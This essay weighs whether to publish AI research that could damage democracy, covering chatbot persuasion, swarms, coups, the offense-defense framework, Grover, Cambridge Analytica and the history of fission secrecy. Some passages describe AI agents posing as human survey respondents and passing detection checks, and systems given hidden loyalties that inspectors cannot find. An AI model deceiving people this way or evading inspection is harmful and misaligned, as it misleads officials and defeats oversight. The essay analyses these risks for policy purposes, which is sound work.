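Ahead of the US midterm elections of November 2026, 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they used chatbots for election information. Suppose 8% of voters in a country of 10 million voters each have one political conversation with a chatbot, and every chatbot favours the same candidate. Suppose also that the conversations raise support for that candidate by 2.5 percentage points among these voters and, generously, that all the added support turns into votes. The candidate would gain 20,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total. If the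 conversations took place a month before the election and only a third of the effect lasted, the gain would be fewer than 7,000 votes.

That could decide a very close election, and a campaign that concentrated on marginal districts could do better, but this is still far from control over an electorate. The 8% figure is also a poor measure of exposure to deliberate persuasion, since someone who asks a chatbot where to vote may get only an address. However, campaigns can also contact voters first. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of campaigns and covert propagandists already using AI to text people and answer their replies.

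Opposing campaigns may also cancel each other out. Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot could raise support for either Harris or Trump, so if both parties reached the same voters with equally good systems, much of the effect would disappear. Parties have always adopted each other's techniques, which makes this a strong objection to the idea that better persuasion automatically threatens democracy.

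But it assumes that both sides have similar access. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind the most persuasive models could decide which positions those models will argue for. An incumbent government might also pressure the companies to refuse its opponents. In either case, more persuasive AI would give power to whoever controlled the models, even if every voter and party could use the same chatbots.

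Evidence from past elections is mostly reassuring, though it involves older technology. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation, ran a Twitter campaign around the 2016 American election. Schroeder and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content and that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They caution that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI could remove some limits on what its human staff could do. They mention deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States as evidence that AI-supported interference is no longer hypothetical, though this doesn't show that the deepfakes changed the results.

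### Synthetic survey respondents

Governments and parties use surveys to learn what the public wants. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI agent could take online surveys while posing as a person. The agent passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. Its answers were also consistent with one another. When it posed as someone over 65, for example, it usually claimed to own a home and reported spending no time at children's sports events. One question told people to type the number 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

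Westwood also reports that the agent can alter the results of a poll when told to. He warns that a foreign state could use such agents to mislead elected officials about what voters want.

Westwood's critics think he showed much less than that. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than surviving on a survey platform, where an agent would need a believable account history and would have to avoid checks that compare many accounts. One of these critics works for Prolific, a survey platform with an obvious interest in the answer, and another used to advise it. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their letter. Even so, they have good reason to object that Westwood withheld his code, because other researchers can't test his central claims without it.

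Later work suggests that the problem depends heavily on the platform. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave their survey to 211 people in person to find out which detection tests ordinary humans pass, then used the five best tests on seven online platforms. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one test, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on MTurk. Some who failed may have been humans who pasted text or looked up answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers another study that found little sign of AI infiltration so far, but two of that study's authors work for Prolific.

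Zhang and colleagues also asked independent experts to build agents that could escape detection. The agents always failed when their designers didn't know the tests. One designer who knew all five tests built an agent that always passed the four it attempted. Running this agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned only $1, so the team considered it useless for making money.

But someone who wants to distort a poll isn't trying to make money. Suppose 1,000 real people are evenly divided between two candidates. Adding 111 false respondents who all choose the same candidate would raise that candidate's share to 55% and cost about $700, which a government or a wealthy campaign could afford. The main obstacles would be getting 111 accounts past a platform's identity checks and learning its tests in advance. This supports the critics' distinction between one survey and a whole platform.

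Even a successful attack on polling would be relatively easy to reverse. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that concerns about AI respondents virtually disappear when interviewers meet people face to face, as they do for two long-running surveys, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey. Elections also provide a check that doesn't depend on polls. The danger would be greater if a government planned to falsify the election, because corrupted polls could make the false result look plausible.

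### How AI swarms might damage a democracy

Schroeder and colleagues define an AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities, work towards shared goals with little human oversight, vary what they write, and adapt to how people respond. The swarm's purpose is to make one operator's message look like the independent opinions of many people.

Schroeder and colleagues describe the routes from swarms to political harm as conditional claims, not as established effects. Their most extreme route ends in emergency rule, and it requires a long series of events:

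1. An operator runs a large number of false personas without the platforms stopping them.
2. The personas reach people who don't already agree with them.
3. Those people mistake the messages for independent opinions and change their own views.
4. Many of them lose confidence in courts, election authorities or official statistics.
5. Leaders use this distrust to postpone an election or reject its result, and no institution stops them.

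Some evidence supports the early steps. AI systems can write convincing messages, and people take account of what others seem to believe. The reach of such messages is more doubtful, as the Russian campaign of 2016 showed. Nobody has shown that an AI swarm can destroy confidence in a court. Whether leaders can then get away with cancelling an election depends mostly on the country.

Long chains of events are also less likely than they sound. If each of the five steps had an even chance of following from the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance of happening. These odds are invented, and a fragile democracy might be much closer to the last step than a stable one. For a decision about publication, the relevant probability is the amount that one paper would add, which is smaller still.

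Several things could prevent this damage. People may move to smaller communities or rely more on professional journalism. Platforms lose money if users leave, so they have a reason to control the mass of false accounts, though Schroeder and colleagues expect them to limit manipulation only as far as their business requires.

Swarms could also do damage in fewer steps. Without changing public opinion, an operator could use a swarm to send thousands of different abusive messages to a journalist or an election official, who might leave public life before anyone established that the abuse was coordinated. Swarms could also fill the web with false stories so that future language models learn from them. Schroeder and colleagues think a pro-Kremlin network of sites known as Pravda is already trying to do this, because it copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. Chatbots trained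 on these stories could repeat them to people who never saw the original propaganda.

### AI-enabled coups

Persuasion and fabricated consensus work by changing what people believe, but a coup can succeed even if most people oppose it, as long as enough soldiers, police and officials obey its leaders. In a 2025 report on how AI might enable coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry mainly that AI systems could do the work of people who might otherwise refuse.

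A small group could use AI to seize power only if several things happened. AI systems would have to become capable of much of the work that keeps a government in power, such as finding opponents, operating weapons and administering the state. Governments would have to hand that work over to them. The systems would have to obey the group even when its orders were illegal, and the plan would have to stay hidden from anyone who could stop it until it was too late. Finally, the group would have to hold on to power after everyone else found out.

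No experiment has tested this sequence, and it's hard to imagine an ethical one. Progress in AI makes the first condition more plausible but is little evidence about the others. Soldiers and officials still do most of this work, so legislatures have time to decide which jobs AI may take over and whose orders it must refuse. If they wait until a government depends on these systems, the officials who could have resisted may no longer be in their jobs.

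Some discoveries would help a coup plotter much more than others. A general improvement in how well AI systems plan would help almost everyone, including a plotter. A reliable method for giving a system a hidden loyalty that inspectors couldn't find would be more dangerous, because a plotter could use it to make the system obey and to keep the plan secret. The evidence that such a discovery could destroy a democracy is weak, but it is clear how the discovery could lead to that harm.

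### Which discoveries could end self-government

A leader who wins by persuasion still needs voters' support at the next election. If most of a chatbot's effect fades within months, the leader has to keep persuading voters while opponents try to do the same. Moving opinions by 10 points is therefore much less damaging than destroying a political system, even if it changes who governs.

Persuasion becomes more dangerous when one success lets the winner change the rules before the effect fades, as in the disinformation ratchet that Ovadya and Whittlestone described. Much of the damage would come from weak institutions, which could also fail after a victory won by ordinary means, but the discovery would still matter if the winner would have lost without it.

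Other discoveries could help rulers stay in power without public support. A security service that can identify anonymous critics and replace disobedient officials with AI has less to fear from either group. Unlike the effects of a persuasive conversation, these capabilities don't wear off, and a government would probably get better at using them over time.

The following ranking starts with the discoveries that could do the most severe damage. It assumes a working democracy.

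| Kind of discovery | Severity of the worst plausible harm | How reversible it would be | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating coercion and government | Extreme: lasting rule by a small group | Least reversible, because the people who could resist may have been replaced | Weak: arguments about mechanisms |
| Identifying dissidents | Very high: opposition can't organise | Hard to reverse, since nobody can make a known critic anonymous again | Good on unmasking people who aren't hiding; limited on those who are |
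| Coordinated false personas | High: silenced critics, or enough distrust to excuse emergency rule | Possible while courts and the press remain independent | Mixed: many of the parts exist, but nobody has tested the whole chain |
| Mass persuasion | Moderate to high: a changed election or referendum | Usually possible at the next vote, but not if the winner has changed the rules | Strong on opinions; weak on votes |
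| Cloned voices and synthetic video | Moderate: a voter deceived or a true recording dismissed | Usually possible once reporters or courts investigate | Good on use in campaigns; weak on effects |
| Synthetic survey respondents | Low to moderate: officials misled about public opinion | Most reversible, through interviews in person | Good on what agents can do; disputed on how common they are |

This ranking is a judgement, and local conditions could change it. Identifying dissidents may be the most urgent danger on the list where a government already jails its critics, and persuasion should rank higher where a simple majority in a referendum can change the constitution.

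The discoveries with the best evidence are mostly not the ones that could do the worst damage, because researchers can run experiments on a nine-minute conversation or an online survey but not on the collapse of a political system. The lack of evidence about coups therefore doesn't show that they can't happen. Researchers also can't estimate the danger of dictatorship from measurements of persuasion, however precise.

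Using AI to identify dissidents stands out because it is among the most severe threats and researchers have shown that part of it works. Lermen and colleagues identified people who weren't hiding. Careful dissidents would be harder to identify, but a security service wouldn't need to find every critic. It could frighten many others into silence by arresting a few, without having to persuade anyone.

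## Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing a discovery can help both the people who would misuse it and the people who would stop them. A paper on voice cloning might help a propagandist forge a phone call from a minister, and it might help a broadcaster recognise the forgery. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a framework for judging which side gains more. They borrowed the idea from international relations, where scholars ask whether a weapon such as the machine gun makes it easier to attack or to defend. The framework is a set of factors, rather than a formula, that researchers can consider for a whole field or a single paper.

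### What attackers gain

The effect of publication depends partly on counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway. If they would have, publication makes no difference to them. An attacker might make the discovery himself or learn it from another attacker. A state that runs disinformation campaigns, for example, may employ researchers who could do the work without reading a published paper. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against thinking only about the most capable attackers, since many others have less talent and computing power. They also deliberately leave out the chance that another research team would soon publish the same result, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

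An attacker also has to find the research, understand it and apply it, which may take money, data or skills that the paper doesn't supply. Sometimes he can use research meant for defence. For example, if a social network publishes the signs it uses to recognise false accounts, the people who run such accounts learn what to avoid.

The more capable attackers are, the better they can use a paper and the less they need it. So publication most helps attackers of middling ability, who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A large security service might already know how to unmask anonymous writers, and a lone extremist might not understand a paper on the subject. A political consultancy with three data scientists could follow the paper, though it couldn't have done the research itself.

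Which attackers benefit depends on what researchers publish. If only a handful of scientists in the world could have made a discovery, even very capable attackers learn from the paper. A finished tool also helps people with almost no skill. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to the parts of an AI discovery. A scientific insight is most useful to strong teams that had almost reached it themselves. Code helps weaker teams, because strong ones can write their own from the paper. A trained model helps people who can't afford to train one.

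The two Brown University students who copied GPT-2 using another group's code were in the middle range. They meant no harm, but a propagandist with similar skills and enough computing power could have done the same.

### What defenders gain

Publication helps defenders less if they would have got the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies employ many AI researchers, so a company like Facebook may discover a threat to its own platform without reading about it in a paper. But the defenders of a political system also include election officials, reporters and dissidents, who rarely have AI researchers to ask. They would learn more from publication than Facebook would, though they might struggle to act on a technical paper.

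A publication can give defenders an idea for a protection or just alert them to a problem. The alert is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters, but it adds little when a technology has one obvious misuse.

What defenders can do with the knowledge depends on three more factors:

- **Resources for finding solutions.** Publication helps more if it leads many additional people to work on the problem.
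- **Whether a solution exists.** A superficial change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works. Some attacks are so powerful that they would overwhelm any defence.
- **The cost of spreading the solution.** One company can change the code of its website in an afternoon, whereas it may take years to persuade millions of people to change a habit.

Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws once the manufacturer has had time to repair them. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, since finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

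In some other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete remedy was to replace all the locks in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing a flaw was normal. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone shelter from one.

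### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers have borrowed too much from computer security. One of their examples is Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. He first criticised OpenAI for holding back GPT-2, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When he later released his own team's model in full, he said such models did carry dangers, but that the dangers were a reason for more openness, as in information security.

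That argument depends on whether defenders can fix the weakness. Because AI systems can stand in for people on the phone, on social media or at an online bank, the weakness they exploit is often an ordinary social practice. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking, a useful and very old habit that a software update can't remove.

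A weakness that is easy to fix for a few people can be very hard to fix for many. An election authority could give each polling station a password, so that someone using a cloned voice couldn't order the staff to close early. But a politician can't agree on a password with every voter who might hear a fake recording of her.

Some researchers have suggested warning society about machine-written text. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that doubting everything one reads is a burden, and that people who try may start to distrust true information as well. In politics this distrust could be as bad as the original problem, because it would help a corrupt minister dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

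Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would enable more misuse than it prevents in a significant fraction of cases, and that this is more common in AI than in computer security. They call their analysis preliminary and accept that some misuses of AI will have good solutions. Their analysis is based on general features of the field, not a count of cases, so researchers can't use it to estimate how often publication would enable more misuse than it prevents.

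They also compare only the effects on deliberate misuse, leaving out other benefits of publication such as economic growth, scientific progress and greater civilian control of science. This is a large omission for discoveries with political uses, because citizens who know about a threat to their institutions can decide for themselves what to do about it. A paper could therefore be worth publishing even if it helped attackers slightly more than defenders.

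Another difficulty is that the framework treats attackers and defenders as different people. They usually are in computer security, but a minister who wants to postpone an election may belong to the same government as the official responsible for protecting it. A team has to decide who the attackers are before it can use the framework, and in politics that judgement is contested.

### Grover and the case for releasing a fake-news generator

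The best-known argument for publishing a dangerous AI system as a defence comes from work on Grover, a model that writes fake news. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover to study how a propagandist might use AI. It wrote articles to match a given headline and details such as the date and the name of a news site.

Paid readers found Grover's rewritten propaganda more trustworthy than the originals. On a trustworthiness scale that went up to 3, articles from known propaganda sites scored 2.19, and Grover's versions scored 2.42. Grover was less good at imitating reputable news, and readers preferred the human-written articles.

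Grover could also recognise machine-written articles. After training on 5,000 of its own articles along with real news, it told the two apart with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. The team argued from this result that keeping generators private would leave people with little defence against them.

Grover could recognise its own writing because generators leave statistical traces. If a model picks words at random from all its predictions, the text becomes less like human writing as it gets longer. Developers usually prevent this by having the model skip very unlikely words, but the absence of those words also makes the text detectable. Suppose a model never uses the words that would make up the least likely tenth of ordinary text. The chance that a person would avoid all of them in a passage of 50 words is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Another copy of the model would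 skip roughly the same words, so it can detect their absence better than a different kind of model can.

Detection accuracy depended on the relative sizes of the generator and the detector. Grover's accuracy was about 90% when the two were the same size, above 98% when the detector was larger, and below 81% when the generator was larger. Detectors trained on only a few articles from the generator they were trying to catch did no better than guessing. Adding thousands of articles from a smaller version of Grover raised their accuracy to about 78%. A social network would therefore find it hardest to detect a propagandist who has just started using a new and larger model.

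The evidence on evasion is mixed. An attacker can try to escape a detector by writing many articles and publishing only those it misses. Zellers and colleagues reported that a related filtering method didn't work well on long texts. But Shevlane and Dafoe cite another report in which the same team found that articles were harder to detect if they had already passed through the detection system, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to give everyone the detector. This is difficult to apply to Grover, because its detector and its generator are nearly the same thing.

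Rowan Zellers, the doctoral student who led the project, defended the release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought the immediate danger was small because Grover still needed a lot of human direction and its articles were easy to detect. He also thought secrecy would achieve little, since the largest version cost only about $35,000 to train and a serious adversary would build something bigger. He argued that researchers couldn't study attacks and defences properly without the model. The team published the code and the smaller versions, and at first gave the largest version only to research teams that applied. More than 30 teams received it this way, and several months later the team released it to everyone.

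The point about cost shows only that rich adversaries didn't need the release. A small propaganda group might not have had $35,000 or anyone who could train a model, and such groups gain most from a finished one. Zellers's first point is stronger. If the generator is weak and the detector works, releasing both does little harm and may teach defenders something before stronger generators arrive. He didn't think this justified releasing everything, and wanted norms to discourage researchers from releasing attacks prematurely without defences.

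*Grover* (2019), the project page, calls the model "not a panacea" and warns that it might do worse in practice and that mistakes in either direction could have serious consequences. Even 92% accuracy is far below the 99.9% that OpenAI thought a usable detector would need. Detecting machine writing also doesn't establish whether an article is true. As honest people use AI to write more of their own text, the fact that a machine wrote something becomes weaker evidence that it is propaganda.

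### Detection, warnings and labels since Grover

More recent experiments suggest that detection can work if attackers don't know the tests. When Zhang and colleagues had experts build AI agents to take surveys, the only agent that passed the detection tests came from a designer who already knew what they were. This is evidence for keeping a detector's details private, though it comes from one study with one successful designer. It isn't a reason to withhold the fact that AI agents can take surveys, which polling companies need to know before they can test for them.

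Detection also has to be practical. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a system for catching cloned voices might have to monitor everyone's phone calls and use a great deal of computing power, and that it might sometimes mistake real people for fakes. A democracy could build such a surveillance system to protect itself from forgery, and a later government could use it for something else.

Warnings face a different problem because people may be persuaded even when they know what is happening. The chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested shifted support for presidential candidates even though participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The warning may have reduced the effect, so the result shows only that a warning isn't enough to stop persuasion.

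A provenance label, which records where a file came from and who has altered it, may be more useful for recordings. It lets a broadcaster prove that an interview is genuine. But forgers can leave the label off, so it protects voters only if they learn to distrust recordings without one. That is another social habit that would take years to spread, and it would make a whistleblower look like a forger if she removed the label from a genuine recording to protect herself.

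None of these defences does much against persuasion by open and honest-looking argument. A detector could show that a chatbot wrote a message, but this does not help a reader who already knows it.

### Facebook likes and Cambridge Analytica

The clearest political test of whether publication warns defenders or instructs attackers is a paper about Facebook, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). The researchers studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles, including their "likes" (the pages and posts they had marked with approval). Many had also taken personality tests. The researchers trained a fairly simple statistical model to predict people's traits from their likes.

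The model correctly distinguished a Democrat from a Republican in 85% of pairs, and a gay man from a straight man in 88%, even though fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked anything explicitly gay. Personality was harder to predict. For openness to experience, the predicted and test scores had a correlation of 0.43, not far below the 0.50 correlation between scores when people took the test twice. For most other traits, the predictions were only about half as reliable as the test.

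At the time, a user's likes were public by default. The team warned that companies, governments or even friends could infer things people hadn't chosen to reveal, without their consent or knowledge, and that this could threaten a person's "well-being, freedom, or even life". But in the same conclusion they suggested commercial uses for psychological profiling, such as insurance advertisements that stress security to anxious people and threats to calm ones.

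Morgan (2018), in *Michal Kosinski*, reports that Facebook made likes private by default within weeks of the paper's publication. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the paper influenced the change. The public was less interested in the danger. Kosinski told Morgan that when he talked about privacy, people asked him why liking curly fries predicted high intelligence.

The change closed only one route to the data. Apps could still collect a user's likes, and those of the user's friends, with that user's permission. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge, where Kosinski had also worked, built a personality quiz that did this. According to documents reported by the *Guardian*, in early 2014 he introduced Cambridge Analytica's parent company, SCL, to the idea of modelling personality from social media. The Swiss publication *Das Magazin* reported that Kogan had approached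 Kosinski on behalf of a company that wanted access to his team's database, and that Kosinski broke off contact after learning that the company worked on influencing elections.

Benton Institute's *The Man Who Saw the Dangers of Cambridge Analytics Years Ago* recounts that John Rust, a colleague of Kogan's, warned the university that Kogan and his client meant to cover the entire US population and use the results in an election campaign. Rust gave this warning about six months before Donald Trump announced his run for president.

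The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, later seized the company's computers, investigated what it had done, and reported its findings in a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020). About 300,000 people had used Kogan's app, and Facebook estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people, or about 290 for each user. Kogan's company passed SCL data on about 30 million American voters, which SCL combined with electoral rolls and purchased consumer records. SCL then predicted each person's political leanings and personality, and grouped similar people as possible targets for advertisements.

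The ICO found that SCL mostly used free, well-known software for data analysis, and saw no sign that the company had developed its own technology. The predictions were somewhat accurate for people whose data had gone into the models, but accuracy was "likely much lower" for anyone else. Some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the company's leaders were telling the public. The ICO suspected that the data had played a part in the 2016 presidential campaign, but couldn't establish which data the campaign had used or how.

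This account of the company is incomplete. A former member of the parliamentary committee that had asked for the findings stressed in Byline Times (2020) that the document was a letter of limited scope, not an official report. The letter dealt with data protection and didn't measure whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

It is hard to show that Cambridge Analytica learned its methods from the 2013 paper. The ICO thought Kogan's approach seemed to build on his own earlier work with likes and personality scores. Cambridge Analytica denied any dealings with Kosinski and said it used a different method. But according to the Computer History Museum's *Big Data Gets Political*, the company copied Kosinski's tool after he refused to sell access to his database. Morgan considers the methods undeniably similar. Kosinski said that Netflix, Facebook and Barack Obama's 2008 campaign were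 already doing more sophisticated things, though he had an obvious reason to say so.

Published research, including this paper, most plausibly made the idea easier to find and to sell. That matters for a company with Cambridge Analytica's level of ability, which could run free software but seems to have needed an academic to tell it about the technique and collect the data. The company may have learned from the paper indirectly, through someone who already knew the field. The harm was probably limited because the technique was weak, which fits the later finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive.

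The paper's warning reached the right defender, Facebook, which fixed part of the problem. Facebook controlled what apps could collect, so it could easily have closed the other route centrally. It announced stricter limits in April 2014 but gave existing apps a grace period. In May, Kogan asked for permission to collect data after that period ended. Facebook refused but left his app running, and in June his company signed its contract with SCL. If the limits had applied to existing apps immediately, SCL would probably have got much less data.

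Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers whether a solution exists and how hard it is to spread. The Facebook case suggests adding whether the defender wants to use it. A bank loses money if it leaves a flaw in its software. Facebook had less reason to hurry, because any harm from an app exposing people's traits would fall on users and their friends, and app developers were valuable to its business. Defenders with weak incentives may need public pressure as well as a warning from researchers, which is a reason to publish a finding widely rather than only report it to the company.

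### A chatbot that persuades twice as well

Suppose a lab discovers a training method that doubles how far a chatbot shifts political opinions, from about 9 points out of 100 to about 18. The lower figure is close to the average that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025. The lab can publish only the result, publish the result and describe the method, or do both and release the trained model.

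Imagine 100 groups that would use such a chatbot to manipulate voters. Ten have strong research teams and will discover the method anyway. Another five could work it out if they knew it was possible. A further 25 could follow a published description, and 50 more could run a finished model but not build one. The last ten couldn't even run the model. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Shevlane and Dafoe describe.

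If the lab publishes nothing, ten groups will have the technique. If it publishes the result alone, 15 will, so total harm will increase by half unless defenders reduce it. They would have to cut it by a third, from 15 units to 10, to return it to its original level. The table gives the reduction needed in each case, assuming defenders would have done nothing without publication. In the last column, each of the ten strongest groups does ten times as much harm as any other group.

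| What the lab releases | Groups that have the technique | Reduction needed if all groups are equally harmful | Reduction needed if the ten strongest do most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | None | None |
| Result alone | 15 | 33% | 5% |
| Result and method | 40 | 75% | 23% |
| Result, method and model | 90 | 89% | 44% |

Publishing the result alone would give defenders most of the warning. Companies that run chatbots could check whether their own products had become this persuasive and stop them from campaigning. Legislators could require campaigns to tell voters when they are talking to a machine. These measures might reduce the harm by 5%, but reducing it by a third would be difficult, because groups with their own models could ignore the companies' rules and perhaps the law.

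Publishing the method would help defenders only if it revealed a weakness they could use. Fact-checkers would know what to look for if the chatbot persuaded people by flooding them with false claims, for example, but they could do very little if it presented good arguments in a better order. The lab could check for such a weakness before publishing, and if it found none, it would have little defensive reason to describe the method.

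Releasing the model would give more attackers access to it and make defence harder, because the lab could no longer refuse political requests or watch for misuse. Outside researchers would learn more by examining the model directly, but they could do most of this work under supervised access. Defenders would have to cut the harm by 44% to 89% for release to be no worse than withholding the model, and no known defence against persuasion is nearly that effective.

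Publishing the result alone is therefore the easiest to justify on security grounds, and publishing the model is the hardest. Whether to publish the method depends mainly on who the lab thinks is dangerous. If it mostly fears a few governments that will discover the technique anyway, publication adds little danger, and even a modest benefit to defenders could justify it. If it fears hundreds of small campaigns and consultancies, it should keep the method private.

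An election authority could also use a more persuasive chatbot to answer false claims about how it counts votes. This is a reason for the lab to give the authority access to the model, but the lab doesn't have to give it to everyone to do that.

The answer would change if knowing the result were enough to work out the method. Suppose 30 groups, instead of five, could rebuild the technique once they knew it worked. Publishing only the result would then help attackers as much as publishing the method, but defenders wouldn't get the details. The lab could test for this by showing a draft of its announcement to a few trusted engineers who hadn't worked on the project. If they could rebuild the technique within a month, a well-staffed consultancy could too.

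## Whether withholding keeps a discovery out of the wrong hands

In the example of the more persuasive chatbot, ten of the hundred groups would discover the method on their own. Withholding it could still be worthwhile if that took them several years. How long a secret lasts depends mostly on how many other people are looking for it and how hard it is to find.

### A simple model of rediscovery

If k groups work independently on the same problem, and each has a steady chance of solving it, at an average rate of r times a year, the expected wait until one of them succeeds is 1/(kr) years. At a rate of 0.2, the expected wait is five years for one group, two and a half years for two, and six months for ten.

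Waits vary a lot around the average. The chance that nobody else has made the discovery after t years is e^(−krt), where e is about 2.718. With ten groups, the secret has about a 14% chance of lasting a year, compared with 67% with two. An election authority that needs a year to prepare for a new kind of manipulation would probably have enough time with two groups, but probably not with ten.

Any delay postpones misuse, which has some value. But as with a planned delay in publication, it prevents lasting harm only if somebody uses the time to build defences. A team that tells nobody about its discovery wastes that time, because nobody else knows what to defend against.

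The model leaves out several things that usually make secrets come out sooner. Research groups read the same papers and use similar tools, so the discovery gets easier for all of them at about the same time. People also leak and steal secrets. A team can also speed up its rivals by announcing that something is possible. If the announcement tripled each group's rate to 0.6, the expected wait with ten groups would fall from six months to two. Nobody has measured these rates for politically dangerous AI discoveries, so the model is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for forecasting.

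### How quickly open models catch up

The closest thing to a measurement of this comes from trained models. Some companies keep their best models closed, letting people use them only through the company's own service, while others publish "open-weight" models that anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared the two kinds from January to May 2026, using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, partly because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret.

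The gap may differ between abilities, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only how well models carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later finding of six to seven months for the same kind of ability. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, since people can remove the safeguards from an open model and nobody can recall the copies.

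These figures all measure models, and ideas may spread differently. Companies compete to match each other's models because customers pay for general ability, but very few groups may be looking for a way to give an AI system a hidden loyalty. Such an idea might stay secret for much longer than four months, but once it leaked it might also spread much faster, because copying a written explanation is easier than repeating an expensive training run.

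The figures are more relevant to a lab that wants to protect the public by keeping a model private. If the model is persuasive because it is generally capable, small groups will probably be able to run something similar within a year. But the lag between open and closed models is a poor guide to how soon they could match a model that is persuasive because of special training.

### The physicists' attempt at secrecy

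The best-known attempt by scientists to keep a discovery secret began in early 1939, when physicists learned that the uranium nucleus can split, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that each split would release neutrons that split more nuclei, in a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, dismissed the idea. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, with a 10% chance. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% wasn't remote if it meant they might die of it.

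In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that he might soon cable a proposal for secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and had asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

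Szilard and his friends then sent Joliot a detailed plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a team in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers.

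Joliot refused in early April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team thought an atomic bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and they feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany, and they had seen an American press release which wrongly suggested that the team in Washington had already announced their result.

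After this refusal the Columbia physicists published too. Later that month the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart concludes that the French results led Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to start official research on nuclear energy.

Secrecy succeeded a year later, after the war had begun. In early 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi's group measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which determined whether carbon could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but agreed when George Pegram, the head of his department, asked. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo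 fission.

In June two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards the same element without noticing the connection. Other scientists protested, which made it easier for Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin to organise a general system of review. Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee let journals publish the harmless papers and passed the sensitive ones to a small number of physicists. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks, and without government involvement, he had stopped the open publication of important American work on fission, more than a year before the United States entered the war.

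### What the secrecy achieved

The main events aren't in dispute. The 1939 plan to withhold results failed, but the 1940 arrangement kept important results out of the journals. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but they never obtained enough of it.

The effect of secrecy is less certain. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war by leading the Germans to a different approach. Other historians give more weight to cost, because German officials also had economic reasons to avoid very pure carbon. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb.

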